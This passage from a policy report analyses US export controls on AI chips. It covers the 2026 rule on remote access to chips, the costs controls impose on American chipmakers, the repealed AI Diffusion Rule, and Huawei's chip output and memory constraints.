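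The threshold is low for training but not negligible. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.8 million H800 hours on 2,048 chips, or about eight weeks. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so 758 of either chip would take about five months to do the same job, if the work divided equally well across fewer chips. Larger models would take far longer.

Several provisions keep operators from avoiding the limit through arrangements that exist only on paper. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two sites. Each site provides 7,912,000 TPP, which is under the limit, but if the sites are linked, the total is 15,824,000 and the operator needs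 a licence. Under this wording, a customer could still rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, though it would struggle to train one large model across them.

The usual de minimis exemption does not apply either, so a covered American chip remains covered inside any foreign-made server, whatever its share of the server's price. Later changes of use are also covered, so an operator that buys chips for local customers and then rents them to Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand.

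The rule also targets smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

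Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Qualifying shipments already on their way when the rule took effect on 19 November can still go ahead if they are completed by 21 December. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

### How closing the gap widened the control

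Chinese companies were using one gap in the control by renting computing power. The rule meant to close this gap broadened the control in all four dimensions. It added a new use, cloud computing for Chinese companies, and five new destinations. It extended the reach of American controls by dropping the de minimis exemption and by covering later changes in how chips are used. It also affected more items, because BIS used the same rule to tighten the presumptions for foundries.

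The change for foundries shows how a control can catch harmless trade. Under the rule, designers in countries that face a licence requirement, including China, have fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip is an AI chip. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) reports that TSMC halted deliveries of 16- and 14-nanometre chips to Chinese designers, who now have to prove that their products comply. These manufacturing processes are about ten years old, and the chips go into phones, televisions and cars. The pause may end once designers supply the proof, but for now it affects products that nobody regards as a route to advanced AI.

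The five-country requirement has a similar effect, because a Thai bank or a Brazilian university that wants AI chips now falls under the licence requirement even if it has no Chinese customers. Officials cannot tell which buyers will pass chips on, so they use the buyer's country as a proxy. BIS tried to limit the requirement's reach by exempting commercial recommender systems and American-owned companies, but somebody has to check each exemption, and operators must now investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

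### Early effects

Companies reacted before BIS had decided many licence applications. Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They add that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have put related loans on hold.

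By early December, SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's work. The figure includes postponed deals, so the lasting loss could be much smaller, but it could also grow if BIS refuses licences in February.

The rule may also slow Chinese AI developers. In a later issue of the newsletter, Parekh cites an article in The Information with a headline about their "dire future" as the United States tightens access to chips and models. It will be hard to measure how much of any slowdown comes from this rule because, as Parekh points out, Washington and the American AI companies moved in the same month against smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones. Chinese developers may also adapt.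 SemiAnalysis expects that they could train models at home and run them in overseas data centres. That would fit the design of the limit, since a company can spread the running of models over many small, separate sites more easily than it can spread training.

### Objections and the reply

Data-centre operators have a fair complaint about how little notice they got. They built and borrowed in reliance on two BIS opinions, and as late as May 2026 BIS told them they could keep using their chips. Less than six months later, BIS issued a rule, without prior notice and comment, that gave them 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster describes as "significant but contestable" the rule's assertions about the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. If BIS pursued those operators, it would be penalising conduct that many of them had good reason to think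 lawful. The aggregate limit also causes practical problems, since an operator with several sites must work out whether the sites count as linked and may need to separate its Chinese customers from the rest.

The five countries can object that the rule treats their companies worse than American ones. A Malaysian-owned data centre needs a licence for its chips while an American-owned one nearby does not, although both could rent to the same customer. Malaysia had already introduced its own permit requirement for re-exports of American AI chips in July 2025. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and a lower status in the American export system, but the rule's summary of those penalties doesn't give a clear standard for governments to meet.

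In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) replied in effect that the existing controls could not work without it, because companies could get around them by computing remotely. This is a strong argument for training. A chip in Malaysia is about as useful to an engineer in Beijing as a chip in Beijing, because a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters in a job that lasts weeks. A Chinese developer that could rent thousands of H100s had little need to import them.

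The physical controls still had some effect. They kept many of the chips in places where Washington could later cut off access, as it did in November 2026, whereas chips inside China would have stayed in use. Renting also brought revenue to American suppliers. This is the best defence of the earlier policy, although Chinese companies keep the models they trained on rented chips after the rental ends.

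BIS's argument also applies to data centres inside the United States, which the rule does not cover. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer a chip abroad, but it does not regulate the cloud service itself.

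## What does a broad control cost the country that imposes it?

The main economic argument against broad controls is that they weaken the industry whose lead they are supposed to protect. A chipmaker that loses its Chinese customers earns less, so it spends less on research, and after some years its technological lead shrinks. The evidence for lost sales is fairly good, but the evidence that they have reduced research or shortened the American lead is much weaker and depends heavily on how fast the rest of the market is growing.

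### From lost sales to a smaller lead

CSIS's *Collateral Damage* explains why lost sales might matter so much in this industry. Chipmakers pay most of their costs before they sell anything, and American ones spent nearly $50 billion on plant and equipment in 2022. They recover the money by selling in volume. Suppose a chip costs $1 billion to design and the company sells a million of them. The design then adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip. If the company loses a quarter of those sales, that figure rises to $1,333, and it must charge more or earn less.

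CSIS warns that, in the worst case, lost sales could start a "death spiral" in which lower revenue leads to less research, which leads to weaker products, which further cuts revenue. The initial loss could be large. China bought 31.4 percent of the world's chips in 2022, and American firms supplied 53.4 percent of those, so their sales to China made up about 17 percent of the world market.

Retaliation can add to the loss. In May 2023 China banned some domestic sales of memory chips from the American company Micron. CSIS thinks the ban probably contributed to a 49 percent fall in Micron's revenue that financial year. But the ban can explain only a small part of the fall, because the financial year ended about three months later and memory prices had collapsed worldwide.

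The argument could fail if a company finds other buyers or cuts something else to protect its research budget. A company may also keep its lead on a smaller research budget if its rivals are far enough behind.

### What happened to the suppliers of listed firms

The most careful evidence on lost sales comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024, revised February 2025), Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied what happens to American companies when BIS restricts one of their Chinese customers. They took 732 Chinese organisations from the Entity List, the list of military end users and the Unverified List, which names buyers whose use of American goods BIS could not confirm. They then used a commercial database of suppliers and customers to find the American companies that sold to these organisations.

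They compared each affected supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer. The comparison ran from three years before a listing to three years after it. Because both groups sold to China, broad shocks such as the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 should have affected them similarly.

The researchers estimated how each supplier's share price normally moved with the market, then measured how far it departed from that pattern after a listing. The share-price analysis covers 250 listings and 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022.

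| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change after a customer's listing |
|---|---|
| Share price, over 20 days | 2.5% abnormal fall |
| Relations ended with Chinese customers not on the lists | up 50–75% |
| New relations with Chinese customers | down 60–68% |
| Revenue | down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | down by 25% of its average level |
| Employment | down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | no significant fall |

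The fall in share price cost the average supplier $857 million in market value. Across 156 suppliers, that is about $134 billion, which the study reports as $130 billion. Banks also made fewer term loans to these companies, charged them more and lent for shorter periods.

The most important result for the question of breadth is that American suppliers stopped selling to Chinese firms that BIS had not restricted, and took on fewer of them as new customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared further listings, or feared liability if a customer passed goods on to a listed firm. Either way, the control was broader in practice than on paper. This caution may have prevented some diversion, but it must also have ended some harmless trade that BIS had decided not to restrict.

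The suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. Three years after a listing, they had no more American customers than before, and the share of their customers in Europe and the rest of Asia had not grown. The listed Chinese firms adapted better. They found new suppliers at home and apparently bought more from foreign companies outside the controls.

These results concern lists of firms, not chip limits. Chip limits restrict fewer products but apply to a whole country. Many of the suppliers also made industrial machinery or electronics other than chips. The company accounts end in 2022, too early to show much effect from the chip rules of that October, so *Collateral Damage* is wrong to attribute the 2.5 percent fall to that month's announcement.

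CSIS also gives a more direct but cruder measure of the chip rules' effect. An index of 30 large semiconductor companies fell 8 percent after the October 2022 announcement and 3 percent after the October 2023 update, and later recovered. These falls also reflect anything else that moved chip shares at the time.

The $130 billion also probably reflects investors' first reaction more than a lasting loss. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a follow-up paper by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that the affected suppliers' share prices later recovered. It traced part of the original pressure on those prices to investment funds, which sold shares in the affected suppliers and in other American exporters to China. The recovery does not cancel the falls in revenue and employment that the earlier study found in annual accounts.

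The study gives only indirect evidence about research. Capital spending held steady, and Crosignani and colleagues infer that the suppliers cut staff in the short term without changing their long-term plans. But capital spending pays for buildings and equipment, so a company could maintain it and still cancel a chip design. The study's main results do not include research budgets.

### A model of losing the whole Chinese market

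Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, a report for the Washington think tank ITIF, estimates the effect on research directly. The report models a hypothetical full decoupling, in which American chipmakers lose all their sales to China at once. The calculation is short:

1. World chip sales in 2024 came to $630.5 billion. China bought 24 percent, or $151.3 billion.
2. American firms supplied 50.7 percent of China's purchases, so they would lose $76.7 billion.
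3. They spent 17.7 percent of their revenue on research. If that share stays fixed, research falls by 76.7 × 0.177 = $13.6 billion, which the report rounds to $14 billion.
4. Their research spending in 2024 was $56.2 billion, so the fall is 13.6 ÷ 56.2, or 24 percent.

The report also covers three partial losses. The research figures below apply the same 17.7 percent share.

| Scenario | Chinese revenue lost | Lost sales | Lost research | Fall in research |
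|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List only | 10% | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | 2% |
| Partial decoupling | 25% | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | 6% |
| Considerable decoupling | 50% | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | 12% |
| Full decoupling | 100% | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | 24% |

The model assumes that lost sales reduce research and does not test whether they do. It treats research as a fixed share of revenue, so a loss of $76.7 billion, which is 24 percent of the $318 billion that American chipmakers earned worldwide, must cut research by 24 percent. Long defends the fixed share as cautious, arguing that companies usually cut research by a larger percentage than their revenue falls. That may be true of a company in trouble, but a very profitable one can maintain its research budget and pay its shareholders less.

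The other important assumption is the size of the lost sales, which the model sets at 10, 25 or 50 percent rather than estimating what any actual rule would do. Long acknowledges that the model describes a much broader policy than the limited controls the United States has imposed. None of the scenarios allows American firms to sell the same chips to other buyers.

In the model, South Korean firms would pick up about $21 billion of the lost sales, European firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and Chinese firms $9 billion. The Korean figure looks too high because the model assumes, for simplicity, that American firms supply half of every kind of chip China buys, including memory, although the report puts their share of the world memory market at only 25 percent. The model then assigns most of those memory sales to South Korean firms. The simplification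 affects each country's share of the lost sales but not the total.

In the model, American firms would spend $78 billion a year on research ten years after full decoupling, instead of $95 billion. This loss of about 17 percent is smaller than the first-year loss because, in the model, sales elsewhere grow faster than sales to China. The $78 billion is still well above what the firms spent in 2024. The model shows no death spiral, in which lower sales and weaker research keep reducing each other, but it could not show one because it omits the effect of weaker research on later sales.

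Long also cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that decoupling would reduce research by $12 billion, or 30 percent. The two estimates are similar, but both are for a complete break between the American industry and China.

### What chipmakers actually spent on research

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compares companies' research spending in the two years before and the two years after both the 2019 listing of Huawei and the October 2022 rules. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, studied the 30 members of the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which includes American companies and some from allied countries. He used their calls with investors to identify the companies affected by each control and a comparison group affected by neither. Two companies were affected by both controls.

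After the Huawei listing, research spending rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected companies. Patent filings rose by 21 percent at the affected companies and 12 percent at the others. After the October 2022 rules, research spending rose by 68 percent at the affected companies and 27 percent at the others. It was too early to count patents for the second period. In the calls that followed the Huawei listing, Schumacher found no manager who said the controls had reduced innovation. He concluded that there was no substantial evidence of harm.

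This is good evidence that the controls did not cause a collapse in research. It is much weaker evidence that they had no cost, because the October 2022 rules restricted chips and tools for AI data centres just as demand for them began to rise rapidly. The companies with the most to lose in China also had the most to gain elsewhere. If their research would have grown by 80 percent without the controls, growth of 68 percent would mean that the controls had left it about 7 percent lower than it would have been, and the comparison would not reveal this.

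The sample is also biased towards successful companies, because Schumacher chose the companies that were in the index in September 2024 and so left out any that had shrunk and dropped out earlier. The groups are small enough for one fast-growing company to raise its group's average, even though each company has equal weight. Managers also have good reason to sound confident when they talk to investors.

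CSIS offers several explanations besides the boom. Governments in the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea were subsidising chipmakers. The affected companies kept their most demanding customers, such as American cloud companies and TSMC, which help suppliers develop new products. The affected companies also had large market shares and high profits, so they could better absorb a loss. CSIS warns governments not to treat its result as a reason to expand controls indiscriminately.

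The three findings are compatible because each study examined a different question. The New York Fed study found that suppliers of listed firms did worse than similar companies with no listed customers. ITIF calculated the effect of losing the whole Chinese market with nothing to replace it. CSIS found that research kept growing at large chipmakers during an exceptional boom. A control can therefore leave a company's sales lower than they would have been, even while its total revenue and research rise.

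The three do not measure the American lead itself, which depends on what Chinese firms do with the sales they gain. In ITIF's model, American firms lose $76.7 billion in sales in the first year. Most of those sales go to other countries and only $9.1 billion to Chinese firms, but that would raise the Chinese firms' 2024 revenue of $28.4 billion by about a third. Their gain would be larger, in proportion to revenue, than the American firms' loss. This does not establish whether the extra revenue would help Chinese firms catch up.

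A control may be worthwhile even if American companies lose money from it. Crosignani and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could raise American welfare. Their own study measures the cost to companies but does not estimate the value of the security gained.

### How the AI boom changes the argument

Nvidia, the company whose products the chip limits target most directly, has grown very quickly under them. Its revenue in the quarter ending 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. It forecasts about $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no revenue from AI processors for Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

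Money does not limit Nvidia's research at its current size, and the company could fund another chip design without selling anything to China. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. That quarterly payout is about twice the research spending that ITIF expects the whole American chip industry to lose in a year of full decoupling. It is also more than twice the roughly $11 billion that Nvidia expects to spend on all its operating expenses, including research, in the next quarter.

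An export control may not reduce a company's sales when chips are in short supply. Suppose a company can make one million chips in a quarter and has orders for 1.2 million from outside China. If the government blocks Chinese orders for another 100,000, the company still sells everything it makes. It loses only the higher price that Chinese bidding might have produced. But if orders from outside China fall to 800,000, the company could have filled the Chinese orders too, so the same control reduces its sales by 100,000.

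A control that costs little in a boom can become expensive in a slump. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, three times its forecast revenue for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If demand from American cloud companies fell, Nvidia would have to find other buyers for much of that supply, and it could not count on China to take any. Its current results are a poor guide to what the controls would cost in a slump. They also do not show how much more Nvidia would have earned with China open, since it might then have ordered more supply.

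Nvidia's results are also a poor guide to other companies. CSIS reports that the American chip designer Qualcomm stood to lose more than $10 billion of revenue in 2024 after Huawei, a former customer, began using its own processors. Phone chips had no boom like the one in AI to offset such a loss. American exports of chipmaking tools to China, by contrast, fell only from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023, perhaps because Chinese factories bought more of the older tools that remained legal. A narrow control can leave a company with other products to sell to the same customers, which is one reason ITIF's full-decoupling scenario is a poor guide to the cost of the existing rules.

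### The AI Diffusion Rule

The studies so far deal with sales to China, but the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have extended chip controls to most of the world. The rule divided countries into three groups, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

| Group | Countries | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
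|---|---|---|
| Close allies | A small group | Almost no restrictions |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | Quotas, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre operators |
| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia and others | Existing bans stay in place |

A company in the middle group could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Each country in that group could receive up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Operators could exceed the quotas if they met strict security and reporting standards. Large cloud companies with trusted status could place up to 25 percent of their AI computing power in the middle group, but no more than 7 percent in any one country. American operators had to keep most of their advanced chips in the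 United States.

The country quota was large for ordinary commerce but small for the biggest AI projects. Its 50,000 H100s have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 791 million, equal to roughly 14,100 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The 1,700 H100s that a company could buy without a licence equal about 480 B300s. A quota on computing power covers fewer chips as chips improve.

The rule also controlled the weights of models trained on the very largest clusters. Companies could not keep these weights in arms-embargoed countries, and could export them only to organisations headquartered in the allied group, under strict security standards.

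The officials who wrote the rule expected greater computing power to bring major advances in AI, so they wanted the largest clusters to stay in the United States and a few allied countries. They also wanted American companies to keep selling abroad, and they hoped other governments would accept American security standards in return for more chips. The Carnegie Endowment calls these aims control, promotion and leverage. Quotas covering nearly every country would also leave smugglers fewer places to go. Smugglers had turned to Southeast Asia after BIS extended controls to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023.

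The rule caused diplomatic problems before it had any effect on trade. India and Israel complained that Washington had left them out of the allied group. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and much of Eastern Europe were also outside it, so the rule treated European Union members unequally. It set out no way for a country to move to a more favored group, which encouraged the view that the United States meant to exclude poorer countries permanently. American companies objected to losing foreign markets, and the software company Oracle argued that the United States should instead "flood the zone" with American products.

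Some of these complaints identify restrictions that added little security. The Carnegie Endowment saw a low risk of smuggling in the European countries outside the allied group. It thought the 7 percent limit on cloud companies added little to the 25 percent limit and the security standards. India was likely to reach its quota quickly because of its size.

But the rule was also too narrow in one respect. The licence-free allowance of 1,700 chips was more than most researchers and small businesses needed, and a buyer could multiply it by setting up shell companies. Thirty such companies could have ordered 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than a country's three-year quota. The Carnegie Endowment proposed cutting the allowance to about 300 chips and doubling it each year for three years as chips improved. It also proposed loosening the rule for friendly countries by admitting more of them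 to the allied group and giving India a higher quota.

A still broader control, requiring licences even for close allies, would have created larger risks. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that it would probably hurt American AI companies, which needed foreign customers as well as electricity for their data centres from countries such as Australia, Canada and Norway. Japan and the Netherlands might have responded by withdrawing cooperation on chipmaking tools, which would have weakened the controls on China. Officials would also have faced thousands of licence decisions. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates.

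In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Companies had been due to start complying on 15 May. Because the quotas never took effect, nobody can measure the sales companies would have lost or the smuggling the quotas would have prevented. The objections are evidence that the rule harmed diplomatic relations, but the companies and governments that objected had an interest in predicting great harm.

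BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exception for making advanced chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. In its announcement, BIS said it was committed to promoting the use of American technology around the world for legitimate commercial purposes.

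The same rule introduced the licence requirements for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May 2025 that without a worldwide system, smuggling would move from one region to another, perhaps to Latin America, and force new rounds of controls. Adding countries one at a time spares most of the world from quotas, but it lets smugglers move to a new country before the controls reach it.

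## Do controls speed up the rival's own chip industry?

Some of the sales that American companies lose in China go to Chinese chipmakers. Critics of the controls argue that the added revenue and experience will help those companies catch up. Defenders reply that Chinese companies still produce only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, largely because the controls also limit the tools and memory they need.

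### How a control creates customers

A new chipmaker struggles to find its first customers because its early products are usually worse than the leader's. It therefore earns little and learns little about how its products fail in use. An export control removes the leader from the market, so buyers have to take the newcomer's product, and their payments and complaints help it design a better one. Even the threat of a control can have this effect, because a company that fears losing its supplier has a reason to pay for a second one.

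*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, CSIS, 2024) argues that the controls have pushed Chinese companies toward domestic suppliers. It says these companies would normally buy the most advanced technology available, most of it from the United States and its allies. After the October 2022 rules, many bought Chinese products even when these were worse, and often treated new American equipment as a last resort. An employee of an American chip company said the rules "poured 'jet fuel' on the Chinese innovation economy".

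Two American toolmakers that could gain from looser controls, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the report. Its argument may still be right, but Whitney and colleagues support it mainly with press reports and examples of Chinese companies changing suppliers. These are good evidence that substitution is happening, but they don't show how much of it the controls caused.

The report distinguishes two kinds of substitution. One is design-out, in which a buyer replaces an American product with a comparable one from a Chinese or third-country supplier. ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, now buys AI chips from the Chinese companies Huawei, Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). One of the agency's sources said Iluvatar had doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 processors this year.

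In design-around, a company develops a different technology that makes the controlled one unnecessary. Advanced packaging is the main example. The controls keep China from buying the machines that print the smallest transistors, but a manufacturer can also gain performance by joining several dies made on older machines. One method, hybrid bonding, stacks dies and connects them through closely spaced copper pads, so signals travel a very short distance and use less power. The Jasminer X4, a Chinese cryptocurrency-mining chip, uses hybrid bonding to stack its logic on top of its memory, according to CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology*.

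Packaging is hard to control because it works at the scale of microns, a thousand times larger than nanometres, and many companies make the equipment. China already accounted for 38 percent of the value added worldwide in chip assembly, testing and packaging in 2022. Wilcox (2026) explains in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* that the packaging controls of 2025 also cannot reach some American know-how, because AMD gave the Chinese packaging company Tongfu a permanent licence to its technology in 2016.

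But packaging also helps the companies that have the better transistors. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its AI chips between the Ascend 950 of 2026 and the Ascend 970 of late 2028. Epoch AI expects the denser manufacturing process to raise performance by only about 20 percent, so larger dies, more dies per package and other design changes would have to supply the remaining 3.3-fold gain. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, and its transistors are about twice as dense as Huawei's. It is also due to stack logic dies in 2028, two years before Huawei plans to do so in an Ascend chip.

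### Evidence from the 2007 military rule

The strongest evidence that a control can cause innovation comes from an older American rule. In June 2007 BIS began to require licences for certain dual-use goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were meant for military use in China. The 2006 draft covered 77 product groups, but BIS dropped 18 after public comments, leaving 59.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the dropped products to build a comparison. They counted a Chinese company as affected if it had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007. The comparison group had imported some of the 18 dropped products but none of the controlled ones. The estimated effect is then

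(change at affected companies after 2007) − (change at comparison companies after 2007)

As in the New York Fed study of listed firms' suppliers, the comparison removes shocks that affected both groups equally. The researchers also adjusted for lasting differences between companies and for year-to-year changes in each county. Their data end in 2013.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the control |
|---|---|
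| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | down 89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | down 55.4% |
| Research spending | up 49.1% |
| Patent applications, all | up 41.3% |
| Patent applications in controlled technologies | up 65.1% |
| Number of active inventors | up 30.4% |
| Sales | down 3.4% |
| Domestic suppliers' patent applications in controlled technologies | up 361% |

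The fall in imports is striking because only one country imposed the rule and it covered only military uses. Exporters in other countries did not make up for the lost American supply. Many American exporters avoided any sale that might expose them to penalties, much as the suppliers in the New York Fed study later dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed.

Domestic suppliers' patenting rose by a large percentage, but from a very low base. Before 2007 these companies filed about 0.02 related patents each per year, and the control added about 0.07. Across the 1,321 affected suppliers, that is roughly 90 extra applications a year. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule. Companies that innovated successfully after 2007 were more likely to be selling these goods by 2014, which may inflate the result.

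The increase in related patents at the affected importers was the most robust result when the researchers tried other methods. When they matched each affected company with a similar one, all the patent results remained statistically significant, but the rise in research spending did not. A second method, which needed a much smaller sample, weakened several of the other results.

Another weakness of the comparison is that BIS chose the 18 products mainly for their military usefulness. If Beijing raised its support for militarily useful technologies after 2007 for its own reasons, the study would count some of that support's effect as a result of the control. The estimates also measure a difference between two groups of companies. If affected companies hired inventors away from the others, innovation in China as a whole rose by less than the table suggests.

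### From patents to leading-edge chips

A patent application is weak evidence of capability because a company can file one for a minor improvement, and the study's count includes utility patents, which protect smaller inventions. Liu and colleagues therefore also counted only invention patents that the Chinese patent office later granted. They found an increase there too, so the result is unlikely to consist only of worthless or copied applications. But a granted patent does not show that a company can make the product cheaply and in large numbers. The affected companies' sales and capital fell relative to the comparison group, and the researchers leave open whether the extra innovation made them more productive.

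The 2007 result may not carry over to AI chips either. That rule covered many kinds of machinery and electronics, and a company that lost one imported part could often still buy the equipment to develop another. Today's controls cover AI chips, the tools that make them and the memory they need. An engineer can invent a better chip without an extreme ultraviolet machine but can't easily manufacture it without one. But the Chinese government and China's largest technology companies now have far more at stake than the buyers in 2007 did, and can spend much more on a substitute. The study is good evidence that companies cut off from a supplier try harder to innovate, but a poor guide to whether they will succeed with leading-edge chips.

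### What Chinese chipmakers produce in late 2026

Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million. Measured in total processing performance (TPP), Huawei's output equals about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million. By that measure, Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the estimated range.

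Earlier estimates of Huawei's output were much lower. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, in which McGuire defends the controls, listed 2025 forecasts ranging from 200,000 chips for all of China (the US Commerce Department's figure) to 400,000 for Huawei alone, and also tested a deliberately aggressive figure of 800,000. The research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei AI cards shipped in China that year, as reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The aggressive figure was about right, although many of those chips contained TSMC dies and foreign memory. McGuire's main conclusion held despite the low forecasts, because the aggressive case put Huawei at about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

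Huawei's most capable chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and similar memory bandwidth to it. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic. But the 950DT has a TPP of about 8,000, more than three times that of the H20, so an American limit that lets Nvidia sell only the H20 in China protects Huawei from the chips that would compete with its best one.

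The price comparison is also now less favorable to Huawei. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Reuters reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for a 950DT card. At this higher price, the B300 offers about 6.3 times as much arithmetic per dollar, if a buyer can get one for $40,000.

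#### Yields and factory capacity

SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Its 7-nanometre process produces substantially fewer working dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The same article cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from wafer to finished product, compared with about three at TSMC.

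Huawei seems to have designed the Ascend 950 around this problem. The earlier 910C used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them from TSMC. The 950, which depends more on SMIC, uses two of about 400. In a simple model, the share of good dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of fatal defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. With an average of one fatal defect per 500 square millimetres, about 26 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 45 percent of the smaller ones. SMIC's actual defect rate may be quite different, but at any rate a larger share of the smaller dies would work. The resulting chip is weaker, though, and McGuire notes that the 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C.

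Even with low yields, SMIC could probably make more processor dies than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. But SMIC has other customers. TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, warned that SMIC's limited capacity could hold back Cambricon, which shipped 116,000 AI cards in 2025 and aims for 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

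#### The memory bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit. Before the December 2024 control took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains in 2026. It estimates that much of Huawei's production this year still depends on foreign memory.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese makers can supply | 750,000 |
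| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of these chips use Chinese HBM, and even that figure may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei sells its own brand of HBM but has not named the manufacturer. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, summarises a report by The Information that Huawei has also asked some customers to find the memory themselves. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year. The shortage is worldwide, so the controls did not cause all of this increase, but Reuters' sources said Chinese buyers typically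 pay several times what others do.

Chinese production is growing quickly from this low base. If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, its output would rise from the equivalent of about 120,000 H100s in 2026 to nearly 1 million in 2028, on Epoch AI's figures. That would still be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. The reason for the gap would change, however:

- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197.
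- In 2028, it would have 11 times as much HBM and get 9 times as much from each gigabyte: 11 × 9 = 99.

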